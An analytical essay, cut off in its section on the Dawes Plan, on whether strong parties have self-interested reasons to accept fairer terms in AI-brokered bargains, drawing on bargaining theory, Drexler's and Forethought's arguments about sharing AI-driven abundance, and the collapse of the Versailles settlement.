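# Legitimacy and stability as reasons for powerful parties to accept fairer AI-brokered deals

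## Why a strong party might prefer fairer terms

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or advises on behalf of one person or organisation, its principal. Such systems already make small deals. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. The models closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human intervention once negotiations began. Economists expect much more of this. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, predicts a dramatic fall in transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

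AI-brokered deals are agreements that AI delegates negotiate or help to draw up. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a society in which everyone has a tireless personal advocate, and neighbours, drivers and firms privately negotiate much of what governments now regulate. One worry is that the stronger side in each bargain will take most of the gains. Optimists reply that a strong party with good advice would hold back, because people resist terms they think unjust, and deals that people resist tend to fail.

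### A farmer, a factory and two loyal delegates

Krier concedes that, under his own proposal, a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory simply because the farmer needs cash now. Suppose, for illustration, that the farmer has a right to clean air, that the factory's smoke would ruin £20,000 worth of crops, and that the factory must spend £100,000 on filters unless the farmer consents to the smoke. Any price between £20,000 and £100,000 covers the farmer's lost crops and saves the factory money. The two sides are bargaining over the £80,000 in between, which economists call the surplus.

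A party's fallback is what it gets if the two sides make no deal, or if their deal later breaks down. The factory's fallback is an expense it can afford, while the farmer's is a missed loan payment and perhaps the loss of the farm. The strong party is the side that loses less without a deal. Here that is the factory, and the farmer is the weak party. Writers on negotiation call the fallback a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, defines it as the most valuable option a party has outside the talks, and counts an agreement as possible only if every party does better than its BATNA.

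Fallbacks alone do not fix the price, since £30,000 and £90,000 both beat having no deal. Within that range, the price depends largely on who can wait longer. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house whose owner would accept as little as £50,000 and a buyer who would pay as much as £70,000. If both are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If the buyer is desperate and the seller is in no hurry, the price rises to about £69,000, because the buyer may prefer paying that today to paying £51,000 tomorrow. Muthoo applies the same reasoning to trade talks between rich and poor countries. The poor country is more eager to sign early, so it gets the smaller share, and the gap between the two countries widens even though both gain.

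The farmer and the factory might each have an intent-aligned delegate, meaning one that tries to do what its principal wants, whatever this means for others. The factory's delegate works out when the loan payment falls due, offers £25,000 and waits. The farmer's delegate works out that the farmer could lose the farm by holding out for £60,000, and advises signing. Neither delegate has malfunctioned. Anthropic asks for roughly this conduct in its published guidance for its Claude models, under which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Honesty would stop the factory's delegate from inventing a rival site, but not from making a low offer and waiting.

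Unequal agents can make matters worse. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways users may differ: whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. *Project Deal* measured the effect of quality by giving some participants a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experiment on consumer purchases, likewise found that users with less capable agents lost money to stronger ones.

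There is some evidence on the other side. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the fallbacks and time pressure of simulated buyers and sellers, and found that language models conceded more when they were strong and less when they were weak, which is backwards. GPT-4.1-nano ended at the seller's best price in four of six scenarios, though the seller had the stronger position in only two. But these were small models from 2025, and I would not expect firms to keep paying for a delegate that cannot tell when it has the stronger position.

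Krier proposes publicly funded delegates for people who cannot afford them, and instant coalitions, in which the delegates of 10,000 residents name a single price to a polluter. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also mentions credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability, but warns that a solution will not come easily. Free or matched delegates close the gap in skill, but they don't change when the farmer's loan payment is due. A coalition can do more because it can leave the factory worse off if no deal is reached. But the factory can still outwait the coalition if all its members need cash this month.

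### The optimists' reply, step by step

Fairer terms are terms that give the weak party more than its fallback and the strong party's power alone would secure. In the example, £60,000 is fairer than £25,000. The case for offering them runs like this:

1. The weak party sees very unequal terms as unjust.
2. It therefore resists. It may sue, strike, sabotage or revolt, or do only the least that the deal requires.
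3. Resistance makes the deal likelier to break down, or costlier to enforce.
4. The strong party bears part of that loss.
5. A far-sighted adviser counts the loss before its principal signs.
6. So fairer terms can serve the strong party's own interest.

Optimists hold that fairness produces legitimacy and that legitimacy produces stability. Legitimacy means that those bound by an agreement believe they ought to keep it, apart from fear or reward. Stability is how long the parties keep an agreement without revolt, war or forced revision. A deal can also be stable because the weak party is afraid, and a deal that everyone thinks is just can still collapse when a harvest fails.

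Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* records an early version of the case for fairer terms, made by the magistrates of Melos, a small island that an Athenian force had come to subdue. The Athenians told them that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must" (Richard Crawley's translation, in a 1914 edition). The magistrates replied that the appeal to fairness was "our common protection", and that Athens needed it too because its own fall would be "a signal for the heaviest vengeance". The Athenians answered that they were content to take this risk.

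The argument's conclusion follows by arithmetic from several factual claims, any of which can fail in a particular case. For example, people may not notice that terms are unequal. After *Project Deal*, participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by the strong model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weak one 4.06. The participants were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, so the result is weak evidence about negotiations over wages or borders. Still, it suggests that a strong party could sometimes take more without provoking anyone. An able delegate on the weak side might change this by telling its principal how poor the terms are.

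Resentment may not lead to action. The farmer could report every release of smoke to the regulator, ask a court to void the contract, or persuade the neighbours not to sell. But a farmer with no money for a lawyer and no neighbours may do nothing. How much the strong party suffers then depends on enforcement, the means by which one party makes the other keep terms it would rather break. It may also matter whether both sides negotiated the terms or the winner imposed them, as the victors did on Germany at Versailles in 1919. The weak party might accept hard terms that it helped to write and reject milder ones that it did not. If so, a generous imposed peace would gain less legitimacy than one would expect from its terms.

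The claim about far-sighted advice concerns AI most directly. A deal with a one-in-twenty chance of breaking down in any year has about a 40 per cent chance of breaking down within ten years, so an adviser that looks only at the first year will miss most of the danger. Developers may not be testing whether AI advisers look further ahead. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, examines whether agents advance their principals' economic interests and identifies cases where an agent transfers value to the other side. By such a measure, a fairer price looks like a loss unless someone also counts the trouble it prevents. Even a far-sighted adviser may not recommend fairer terms, because a strong party that collects most of its gain early can do well from terms that will not last.

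### The general condition

The argument can be put as a comparison of two expected payoffs to the strong party. Let F be what it gets if it offers fair terms and the deal holds, and U what it gets if it offers unfair terms and the deal holds. Let qF and qU be the chances that each deal breaks down, B the fallback that the strong party then receives, and cF and cU the costs of enforcing each deal. Fairness pays if

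(1 − qF)F + qF·B − cF > (1 − qU)U + qU·B − cU.

Moving the terms around gives a version that is easier to read:

U − F < qU(U − B) − qF(F − B) + (cU − cF).

A strong party does better with fairer terms when it gives up less than it saves in expected losses from breakdown and in enforcement. Unfair terms can provoke some resistance and still be better for the strong party, if it would lose less from that resistance than from the concession.

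The factory's choice shows how demanding this is. Its gains are its savings compared with buying the filters. In this example, if the deal breaks down, the factory gets its money back and buys the filters, so B is zero. The breakdown chances and enforcement costs below are invented, like the prices.

| Price paid to the farmer | Factory's gain if the deal holds | Chance of breakdown | Enforcement cost | Expected gain |
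|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | £75,000 | 50% | £10,000 | £27,500 |
| £35,000 | £65,000 | 20% | £4,000 | £48,000 |
| £60,000 | £40,000 | 10% | £1,000 | £35,000 |

The factory does better with the equal split at £60,000 than with the harsh price of £25,000, but only because the harsh deal is so likely to break down. If the chance of breakdown were below 40 per cent, the harsh price would be better for the factory. On these figures, the factory does best with the middle row, where it adds £10,000 to the harsh price, enough to calm the farmer, and keeps the rest. A self-interested party therefore has reason to offer only enough fairness to prevent expensive resistance, and that may be far short of an equal split.

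Fair terms reduce the chance of breakdown only if the weak party believes they will last. The strong party may face a commitment problem, meaning that it cannot convince others it will keep a promise once doing so no longer benefits it. A court can hold the factory to its contract, but Krier admits that rulers cannot credibly promise not to exploit their power later, because no outside body enforces contracts against them. He hopes that public records of every bargain and automated audits would make such a breach politically damaging. If the weak party doesn't believe fair terms will last, qF stays high and the strong party has less reason to offer them.

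Suppose finally that the strong party has overwhelming enforcement, so strong and cheap that resistance cannot change the outcome and costs it almost nothing. Cameras that recognise faces are one technology that might bring a government closer to this. The two breakdown chances are then equal, at some value q below 1, and both enforcement costs are negligible. The condition shrinks to

(1 − q)(F − B) > (1 − q)(U − B), which is the same as F > U.

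If the terms only divide a fixed surplus, the strong party's gain from fair terms (F) is by definition smaller than its gain from unfair terms (U), because fairer terms give more to the weak party. Fairness can then benefit the strong party only through effort, knowledge or trade that the weak party gives willingly if it accepts the terms. For example, the farmer, who walks the boundary every morning, might be able to warn the factory of leaks in time to save it £40,000 in fines. A resentful farmer would not call, and the factory could not prove what the farmer had noticed. With the warnings, F rises from £40,000 to £80,000, which is more than the £75,000 of U. Fair terms lose this advantage if the factory installs sensors that find the leaks just as well.

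Money may also be the wrong unit for F and U, because an extra million matters less to a party that is already very rich. This supports Eric Drexler's case for sharing when AI multiplies resources.

### Sharing because it is right and sharing because it pays

A strong party can have a moral reason to share, for instance that the farmer has a just claim to half the surplus, or that poverty is a bad reason for a low price. Such reasons do not depend on qU or cU, and they still apply when the strong party has overwhelming power to enforce a deal. The optimists' reply offers a strategic reason instead. The weak party's sense of justice affects how it will behave, so the strong party has reason to consider it even without sharing it. But if persuading people that terms are fair costs less than making them fair, the strategic reason favours persuasion, even if the terms remain unfair.

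David Hume described the extreme case in the eighteenth century, in a passage that *Hume on Resentment* discusses. He imagined rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought our dealings with them could not be called society, which requires a degree of equality, and that they would have no part in the conventions that create duties of justice. They could still resent their position, but this would give the strong party no strategic reason to treat them better unless it wanted something they could withhold.

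## Drexler's case for sharing when AI multiplies resources

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for sharing on the grounds that extra wealth is worth less the more someone already has. In a 2018 talk in London, he asked what would happen to rivalry over resources if AI automated most production, including research, and humanity had a thousand times as much to divide.

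Drexler starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only at the other's expense. If the stock grows by 50 per cent and one party takes nine tenths of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other party with 200 times what it had. Many different divisions would then make both sides far better off. Drexler calls such futures "Paretotopian", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

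In the talk, Drexler argued that "greed brings risk", because a party that tried to take nearly everything would start an avoidable conflict and endanger an enormous gain for the sake of a slightly larger one. In his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), he added that "outcomes perceived as reasonably fair are more likely to gain support and succeed", but he gave no evidence for this. Reasonably fair outcomes could still be unequal. In the talk, he imagined billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

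### What the larger share is worth

Drexler measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so every doubling counts the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million. He shows the effect in diagrams, but the risk worth taking to grab more resources is also easy to calculate.

Suppose two parties start with half each and the total grows 1,000 times. A party that accepts half ends up with 1,000 times its original holding, which is worth ln 1000 = 6.91. A party that gets nine tenths ends up with 1,800 times its original holding, worth ln 1800 = 7.50. If a failed grab leaves it where it began, failure is worth zero. With a probability r of failure, the grab is worth (1 − r) × ln 1800, and sharing is better if

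r > 1 − ln 1000 / ln 1800 = 7.8%.

The same calculation gives the break-even risk in other cases. The linear row shows units gained, where the original total was 1.

| Starting share | Growth in the total | Utility | Value of accepting half | Value of getting nine tenths | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.5 times | Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| Half | 10 times | Logarithmic | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
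| Half | 1,000 times | Logarithmic | 6.91 | 7.50 | 7.8% |
| Half | 1,000,000 times | Logarithmic | 13.82 | 14.40 | 4.1% |
| Half | 1,000 times | Linear | 499.5 | 899.5 | 44% |
| Nine tenths | 1,000 times | Logarithmic | 6.32 | 6.91 | 8.5% |

With logarithmic utility, nine tenths of the total is always worth 0.59 more than half, however large the total becomes. The loss from a breakdown keeps rising with growth, so the risk worth taking for that 0.59 keeps falling. In the general condition for fairness to be worthwhile, the concession becomes small compared with that loss. With linear utility, where every unit counts as much as the last, growth barely strengthens the case for sharing. The break-even risk falls only from 47 per cent after tenfold growth to 44 per cent after thousandfold growth.

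The last row concerns a strong party that starts with 90 per cent of the total and could keep that share. It should accept 50 per cent if insisting on 90 would add more than 8.5 per cent to its risk of losing the whole gain. Dropping from 90 per cent to 80 is worthwhile if this removes a risk of just 1.7 per cent, while dropping from 60 to 50 has to remove a risk of 2.8 per cent. A calculating strong party would therefore usually stop partway, like the factory that did best with a middle price.

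These figures all assume that the fair deal carries no risk. If an equal split has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing, the grab is worse only when its chance of failure exceeds 17 per cent. If both are equally likely to fail, the grab is better. Sharing could even be more dangerous, because it gives a rival 500 units that it might spend on weapons.

A failed grab could also leave a party much poorer than before. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. If a war left the aggressor with a thousandth of its original wealth, the break-even risk in the main example would fall from 7.8 to 4.1 per cent.

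### Wants that more wealth does not satisfy

Drexler thinks a logarithmic measure of utility may exaggerate the appeal of a larger share. Most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about receiving a windfall of $200 million a year instead of $100 million, but a logarithm values the two doublings equally. Some wants also have a limit, so someone who could not use more than 500 units would have no reason to accept any extra risk for 900.

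However, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) suggests that very rich people may turn to wants that do not run out. Once they have satisfied the wants that money meets quickly, they may care more about those, selfish or moral, for which extra resources lose value most slowly. For example, somebody who wants to fill as many star systems as possible with happy people might value the thousandth system as much as the first. For that person, the relevant break-even risk is 44 per cent. Forethought, a research organisation, also expects that such parties would gain little by trading with one another.

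Growth cannot raise everyone's rank. Drexler suggests that people may mind inequality less when everyone lives well, but he concedes that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". Suppose a party cares equally about the logarithms of its own wealth and of its wealth relative to its rival's. A nine-to-one advantage adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the value of a successful grab, which raises the break-even risk from 7.8 to 29 per cent. A party that cared only about the ratio would attempt the grab however small its chance of success, if failure only returned it to equality.

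The payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) have a similar problem. Drexler considers two great powers that each get 95 if both cooperate, while a winner gets 100 and a loser gets −100. A state would have to be more than 97.5 per cent sure of winning for a bid for domination to make sense. In a footnote, he admits that figures based on material welfare "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary". If victory were worth 150, a state would need to be only 78 per cent sure.

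Drexler also specifies that the parties must face what is in effect a single choice about one large expansion. AI might instead enrich them year by year, and thousandfold growth is roughly ten doublings. If they bargain over each doubling separately, and a failed grab forfeits only the current one, a party would break even on grabbing the first at a 46 per cent risk of failure. The same party would refuse a risk of 8 per cent if it considered all ten together. A far-sighted adviser could warn its principal that a fight over the first doubling might also forfeit the other nine.

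### How much danger a grab adds

If the strong party values wealth logarithmically, it matters a great deal whether a grab adds a risk of 10 per cent or 1 per cent. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that no government can be confident of winning, because none can know which capabilities AI research will produce next, what a rival has developed or stolen, or how weapons that do well in trials will perform in war. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

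A state that believes it is losing may also attack. Drexler gives the example of a nuclear explosion high above the sea, which could destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly harming people. But a state might do this out of fear, without judging whether the terms on offer are just. Generous terms would not reassure it if the other side could later take everything back.

The weaker state might not react in time. The think tank IAPS, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American AI projects closely, but notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect to lose has no reason to strike first. Drexler accepts that one side's lead could eventually become large enough for it to dominate the other. At that point, seizing resources instead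 of sharing them might add almost no risk.

Abundance reduces the weak party's incentive to resist a grab as well as the strong party's incentive to attempt one. A party that started with half and receives a tenth of the thousandfold total is 200 times richer than before, which is worth 5.30, compared with 6.91 for an equal share. If losing a fight would return it to its starting point, it should fight for half only if it is more than 77 per cent sure of winning. A grab is therefore dangerous only if the weak party is angry enough about the injustice to act against its material interest, or fears what the strong party will do with its power.

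Drexler regards this fear as reasonable. In the talk, he said that people object to others having vast resources because the owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He proposes that states use AI to build defences so strong that attacking becomes pointless, and combine them with inspections that reveal threats without exposing other secrets. He maintains that this could work even if one side were much richer, but in the 2024 essay he leaves it to further research to show how. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr also looks to restraint and resilience on both sides, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

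Katzke (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying a partner who cooperates, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so. In the thousandfold example, betraying a cooperative partner is the better choice only if it adds less than 7.8 per cent risk. Katzke also warns that racing states might lose control of the AI, a danger that would count against a grab even if the weak party did nothing.

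### Cheaper bargains and faster growth

Krier writes about everyday bargains and relies on politics to decide what each side brings to them. Before two delegates can negotiate over noise, somebody must decide whether people have a right to make it or a right to quiet, which determines who pays whom. Krier calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", since it affects who ends up richer and therefore what each person can afford to bid later. He would start from the rights courts have developed over centuries and let democratic governments change them, although he thinks those governments have become slow, captured and dysfunctional. On matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have delegates cast equal votes instead of bidding.

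This could protect the farmer better than an appeal to the factory's long-term interest. A legislature that strengthens the right to clean air improves the farmer's fallback, even if the factory doesn't care about fairness. But the protection lasts only while the state is stronger than the factory and willing to act against it. Krier wants the state to define rights and enforce contracts, so when the strong party is the government, or can control it, the weak party has only the publicity and audits that he hopes will restrain rulers who cannot bind themselves.

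*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (Ammann, 2026), an essay Ammann wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, builds on Krier's idea. She accepts that easier bargaining will not make the outcome fair, because each party's gains typically depend on what it already owns. She suggests that this "may be acceptable" if everyone's wealth grows quickly. In her example, Alice starts with two units, Bob starts with one, and both holdings double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches her current level only a year later.

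On Drexler's view, a given ratio between two parties' resources matters less when those resources double faster. If Alice has twice as much as Bob and both holdings grow at 3.5 per cent a year, Drexler's figure for typical world growth, Bob is 20 years behind her. If both double every year, even a nine-to-one gap puts him little more than three years behind. The comparison works only if both holdings grow at the same rate. If Alice started with twice as much and her holdings tripled each year while Bob's doubled, she would have 115 times as much as him after ten years, and he would be nearly seven years behind. Even a one-year delay could be dangerous if Alice could use that lead to disarm him.

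Ammann recognises this danger. She hopes that people and AI systems will form coalitions that invest heavily in defence, so that a powerful outsider gains more by joining than by attacking. She also argues that an actor with a whole universe to expand into has better uses for its effort than fighting over Earth. A reader replied that algae take whatever they can reach, including a contested patch when there is open water elsewhere. Ammann's plan would fail against an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody else could stop it from imposing its will. She expects AI to advance gradually, at least for the next few years, which makes the single, all-or-nothing choice in Drexler's argument less likely to arise.

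### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

A party that doesn't know whether it will be strong has a selfish reason to insure itself against being weak. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. If the odds are even and utility is logarithmic, this gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000.

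As one country pulls ahead, it demands more. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would still accept half of the total. Above about 92 per cent it would not, and at 99 per cent it would insist on at least 91 per cent of the total. The 92 per cent limit resembles the threshold in the thousandfold example because a country with a better chance than that has less than an 8 per cent risk of losing, which is too little to make it give up half.

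Delay tends to reduce what the countries can gain from a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will give one country or the other a 90 per cent chance. The surplus to bargain over will then fall from 9,800 units to about 6,000, whichever country the news favours. Forethought shows that the surplus shrinks on average from any starting odds. The leading country has more reason to wait, but its rival can offer it a larger share to sign now.

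The argument requires both countries to agree on the odds. If each thought itself 95 per cent likely to win, neither would accept half. The argument also requires logarithmic utility. If every unit were equally valuable, the gamble at even odds would be worth 5,000.5 units to each country, and an equal split would offer no improvement.

Forethought also worries that people will sign away too much before they understand what they own. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10 per cent, and letting a later AI model cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start. But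 a country that had won the race might use the cancellation rule to escape its promise to share.

Even without an escape clause, the winner could break its promise. Forethought acknowledges that sanctions and a bad reputation would not deter a country that could take almost everything. The countries would have to solve this commitment problem while they were still roughly equal. They might expand in step, with each ready to retaliate against small breaches. They might give AI systems the authority to punish any breach, including one by the country that built them, or jointly create a military force under AI control to enforce the treaty. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination could work. But a country might make decisive progress in secret, and each side would struggle to check what the other's enforcement systems would do. A 20-year agreement would be easier to sign,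 but one country might be much stronger by the time they renegotiated.

Growing in step may also conflict with Drexler's plan for overwhelming defences. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. Forethought suggests that AI rivals might likewise want to keep a way to disable each other's systems, at least at first. Perfect defences would stop the strong party from robbing the weak one, but they would also protect the strong party from retaliation if it stopped sharing.

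## The Treaty of Versailles and its collapse

The Treaty of Versailles, the peace that the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, is the usual example of harsh terms that failed. German delegates signed it on 28 June 1919, under threat of renewed war. Germany stopped paying cash reparations in 1922, rearmed openly in 1935 and sent troops into the forbidden Rhineland in March 1936. The familiar explanation, which closely fits the optimists' reply, is that the victors took too much, Germans thought the terms unjust, and their anger eventually destroyed the settlement. But the Allies had given up enforcing much of the treaty before Hitler took office, so German anger may not have been the main cause of its collapse.

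### The terms

The Allies settled the terms among themselves and allowed Germany only written comments. Germany lost its colonies and about a tenth of its territory and people. France recovered Alsace-Lorraine. Newly independent Poland received Posen and most of West Prussia, which separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. The Allies cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. They also barred German troops and fortifications from the Rhineland, which covered all German land west of the Rhine and a strip 50 kilometres wide east of it. Allied troops were to occupy the western side for up to 15 years.

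In Article 231 of the *Versailles Treaty* (1919, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images), Germany accepted responsibility, for itself and its allies, for all the loss and damage their aggression had caused. In Article 232, the Allies conceded that Germany's resources were "not adequate" to make all of it good. Marks (1978) points out in *The Myths of Reparations* that Article 231 does not mention guilt. Its purpose was to give reparations, the payments for war damage, a legal basis. Austria and Hungary signed the same clause and did not read it as a confession. But German politicians denounced it for years as a claim that Germany alone had caused the war, and they convinced many people who had never read it. How unjust the terms seemed to Germans therefore depended partly on what their leaders told them.

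The Allies did not fix the bill until 27 April 1921, when the Reparation Commission, the Allied body in charge of payments, announced a total of 132 billion gold marks, at roughly four marks to the dollar. Marks describes this as the smallest sum that the public in the receiving countries on the Continent would tolerate. Allied experts knew that Germany could not pay it. Eight days later, in the London Schedule of Payments, the Allies divided the debt into three sets of bonds. They never expected to collect the C bonds, which were worth 82 billion marks and served mainly to persuade their own voters that the full demand still stood. The A and B bonds, worth 50 billion, represented what the Allies thought Germany could pay. By Marks's reckoning, Germany had offered more than this in April. It eventually paid about 20.6 billion, including nearly 8 billion before May 1921, mostly in credit for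 state property in the territories it had lost.

The Allies had made their terms look harsher than they were. They provoked all the resentment that a bill for 132 billion gold marks could cause, with no prospect of collecting the money.

### Keynes and his critics

John Maynard Keynes represented the British Treasury at the peace conference, resigned in protest, and published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* at the end of 1919. He complained that the treaty contained "nothing to make the defeated Central Empires into good neighbors".

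Keynes argued that Germany could not pay, in a text the Economics Network reproduces as *The Capacity of Germany to pay Reparations* (1919). Germany could pay foreigners only by selling more abroad than it bought. In the five years before the war, its imports had exceeded its exports by an average of £74 million a year, and it had covered the gap with income from ships, banking and foreign investments. It had since lost most of that income. Keynes found little room for the main exports to grow, because woollens needed imported wool, and Germany had lost a third of its coal and three quarters of its iron ore. On assumptions he thought generous, he allowed £100 million a year for reparations. Thirty years of such payments had a present value of about £1.7 billion, and property that Germany had to hand over brought the total to £2 billion. Keynes called this a safe maximum and doubted that Germany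 could reach it.

Keynes opposed crushing terms on moral grounds. He wrote that reducing Germany to servitude for a generation was detestable, "even if it were possible, even if it enriched ourselves". He also gave a strategic reason in *Remedies*, the last chapter of *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. If the Allies set out to impoverish central Europe, he wrote, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp". He expected a civil war between reaction and revolution that would ruin the winners as well. He thought a smaller bill would cost France little because France would never collect the larger one.

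Keynes proposed reparations of $10 billion, or about 40 billion gold marks. He would have credited Germany with $2.5 billion for ships and other property it was surrendering, and let it pay the rest from 1923 in 30 yearly instalments without interest. A free trade union would have opened markets to German goods. He also wanted the Allied governments to cancel the nearly $20 billion they owed one another, about half of it to the United States. The plan depended on this cancellation, because without it France would have had to rebuild its ruined provinces and repay its own loans with less German money.

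*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) puts Germany's initial debt at up to 260 per cent of its 1913 output. If we treat the 132 billion as equal to that share of output, we can roughly scale the other sums.

| Sum | Billion gold marks | Share of German output in 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced in April 1921 | 132 | 260% |
| A and B bonds | 50 | 98% |
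| Keynes's proposal | 40 | 79% |
| Paid by the end | 20.6 | 41% |

The A and B bonds look close to Keynes's figure, but they carried interest. Keynes proposed instalments of about 1 billion marks a year, whereas the schedule required a little over 3 billion in 1922.

The French economist Étienne Mantoux argued against Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946) that Germany had ample resources to pay reparations, if it had truly wanted peace. Keynes had expected German iron and steel output to decline, but by 1927 steel output was about 30 per cent above its 1913 level. Mantoux also calculated that Germany's yearly spending on rearmament from 1933 to 1939 was about seven times the annual reparations payment that Keynes had thought it could not afford.

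Germany's rearmament is weaker evidence against Keynes than it looks. He had warned against confusing what a country can produce at home with what it can sell abroad, and building tanks for the German army earned no foreign currency to pay reparations. Hitler could also hold down wages by force, which no elected government of the 1920s could have done.

Later historians have argued more about Germany's willingness to pay than about its capacity. Marks notes that German tax rates were far below those in the victor countries. She cites government records indicating that in 1922 and 1923 ministers put off reforming taxes and stabilising the currency because they hoped for a large cut in reparations. In *American "Reparations" to Germany, 1919-33*, Schuker (1988) argues that Germany borrowed more from Americans than it paid to the Allies and then defaulted.

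Germany handed over an average of about 3 per cent of its 1913 output a year for 13 years. This was a heavy burden, but hardly an impossible one. Germany could probably have paid much more of the 50 billion if it had accepted the debt as just. But voters anywhere would rather not pay such a bill, and a government that expects its creditors to give way has reason to delay even if it thinks the debt is fair.

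### Default and the Ruhr

Germany fell behind on its coal deliveries almost at once. Between January 1920 and January 1922 it delivered about 71 per cent of the coal it owed, although the Allies lowered the quotas several times. Germany was short of coal itself, so this record is weak evidence of its motives.

In March 1921 the Allies occupied the area around Düsseldorf and took over customs posts in western Germany. Germany accepted the London Schedule and paid the first billion marks in full that summer. The Allies then returned the customs posts but stayed in Düsseldorf. The schedule called for more than 3 billion marks in 1922, but Germany paid about 435 million in cash, and its deliveries of goods also fell short. Cash payments ended in the summer of 1922. Resentment can hardly explain the change, since Germans had no better opinion of the treaty in 1921 than in 1922. The government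 paid while the Allies held the customs posts, which it badly wanted back.

Germany claimed that inflation caused its defaults and that reparations caused the inflation. Marks replies that the inflation began during the war, accelerated when Germany was paying very little, and was mildest in the late 1920s, when it paid most. Her timing argument is not decisive, because people may abandon a currency over payments they expect in the future. Thies (2024) argues in *Reparations, Hyperinflation, Unemployment and the Rise of Adolph Hitler* that the demand for huge sums contributed to the hyperinflation even though Germany arguably made no net payments.

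The Allies disagreed about what to do. British leaders opposed enforcing large payments because they thought Britain's prosperity depended on a quick German recovery, and they feared that Germany would flood foreign markets if it had to export enough to pay. France wanted security before it granted any delay. In late December 1922 the Reparation Commission declared Germany in default on timber by three votes to one, with Britain dissenting. Nobody disputed the shortfall, which left France with 29 per cent of the sawn timber it was owed. In January the commission declared the thirty-fourth default on coal in 36 months. On 11 January 1923 French, Belgian and Italian engineers entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, with French and Belgian troops to protect them.

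Marks thinks France was defending the whole treaty. France had already failed to make Germany hand over alleged war criminals or obey the military clauses. Premier Raymond Poincaré knew that Germany had the stronger economy and would pull ahead permanently unless it bore some of the cost of rebuilding France. By this account, France, the strong party of 1919, was already weaker than Germany in everything except troops.

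Workers and officials in the Ruhr refused to cooperate with the occupiers, and the German government supported them by printing money. The mark became worthless, and in September 1923 Germany called off the resistance. France had won in a narrow sense. Marks calculates that the occupation earned nearly 900 million gold marks after costs. But Britain had refused to take part, the franc was weakening, and France needed foreign loans that came with conditions. German resistance had turned an operation to collect coal into a large military one, which France was too isolated to repeat.

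### What the Allies gave up before 1933

American bankers and officials shaped the next settlement. *Reparations*, an article on the site American Foreign Relations, explains that they regarded Germany as Europe's industrial "power plant". They feared that a slow recovery would shrink world markets, inflame German nationalism and help the Bolsheviks. This was the far-sighted self-interest the optimists hope for, although the Americans were giving up more of France's money than their own.

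The Dawes Plan of 1924 lowered Germany's payments to 1 billion marks a year at first, rising to 2.5 billion. Foreign investors lent Germany an initial 800 million marks, France agreed to leave the Ruhr, and new rules made it much harder for France to act alone after a default. Germany then paid on time, but largely with borrowed money, so its record is weaker evidence for fairer terms than it seems. The plan suspended transfers to the Allies if they threatened Germany's currency, which encouraged private lenders to expect Germany to repay them first.

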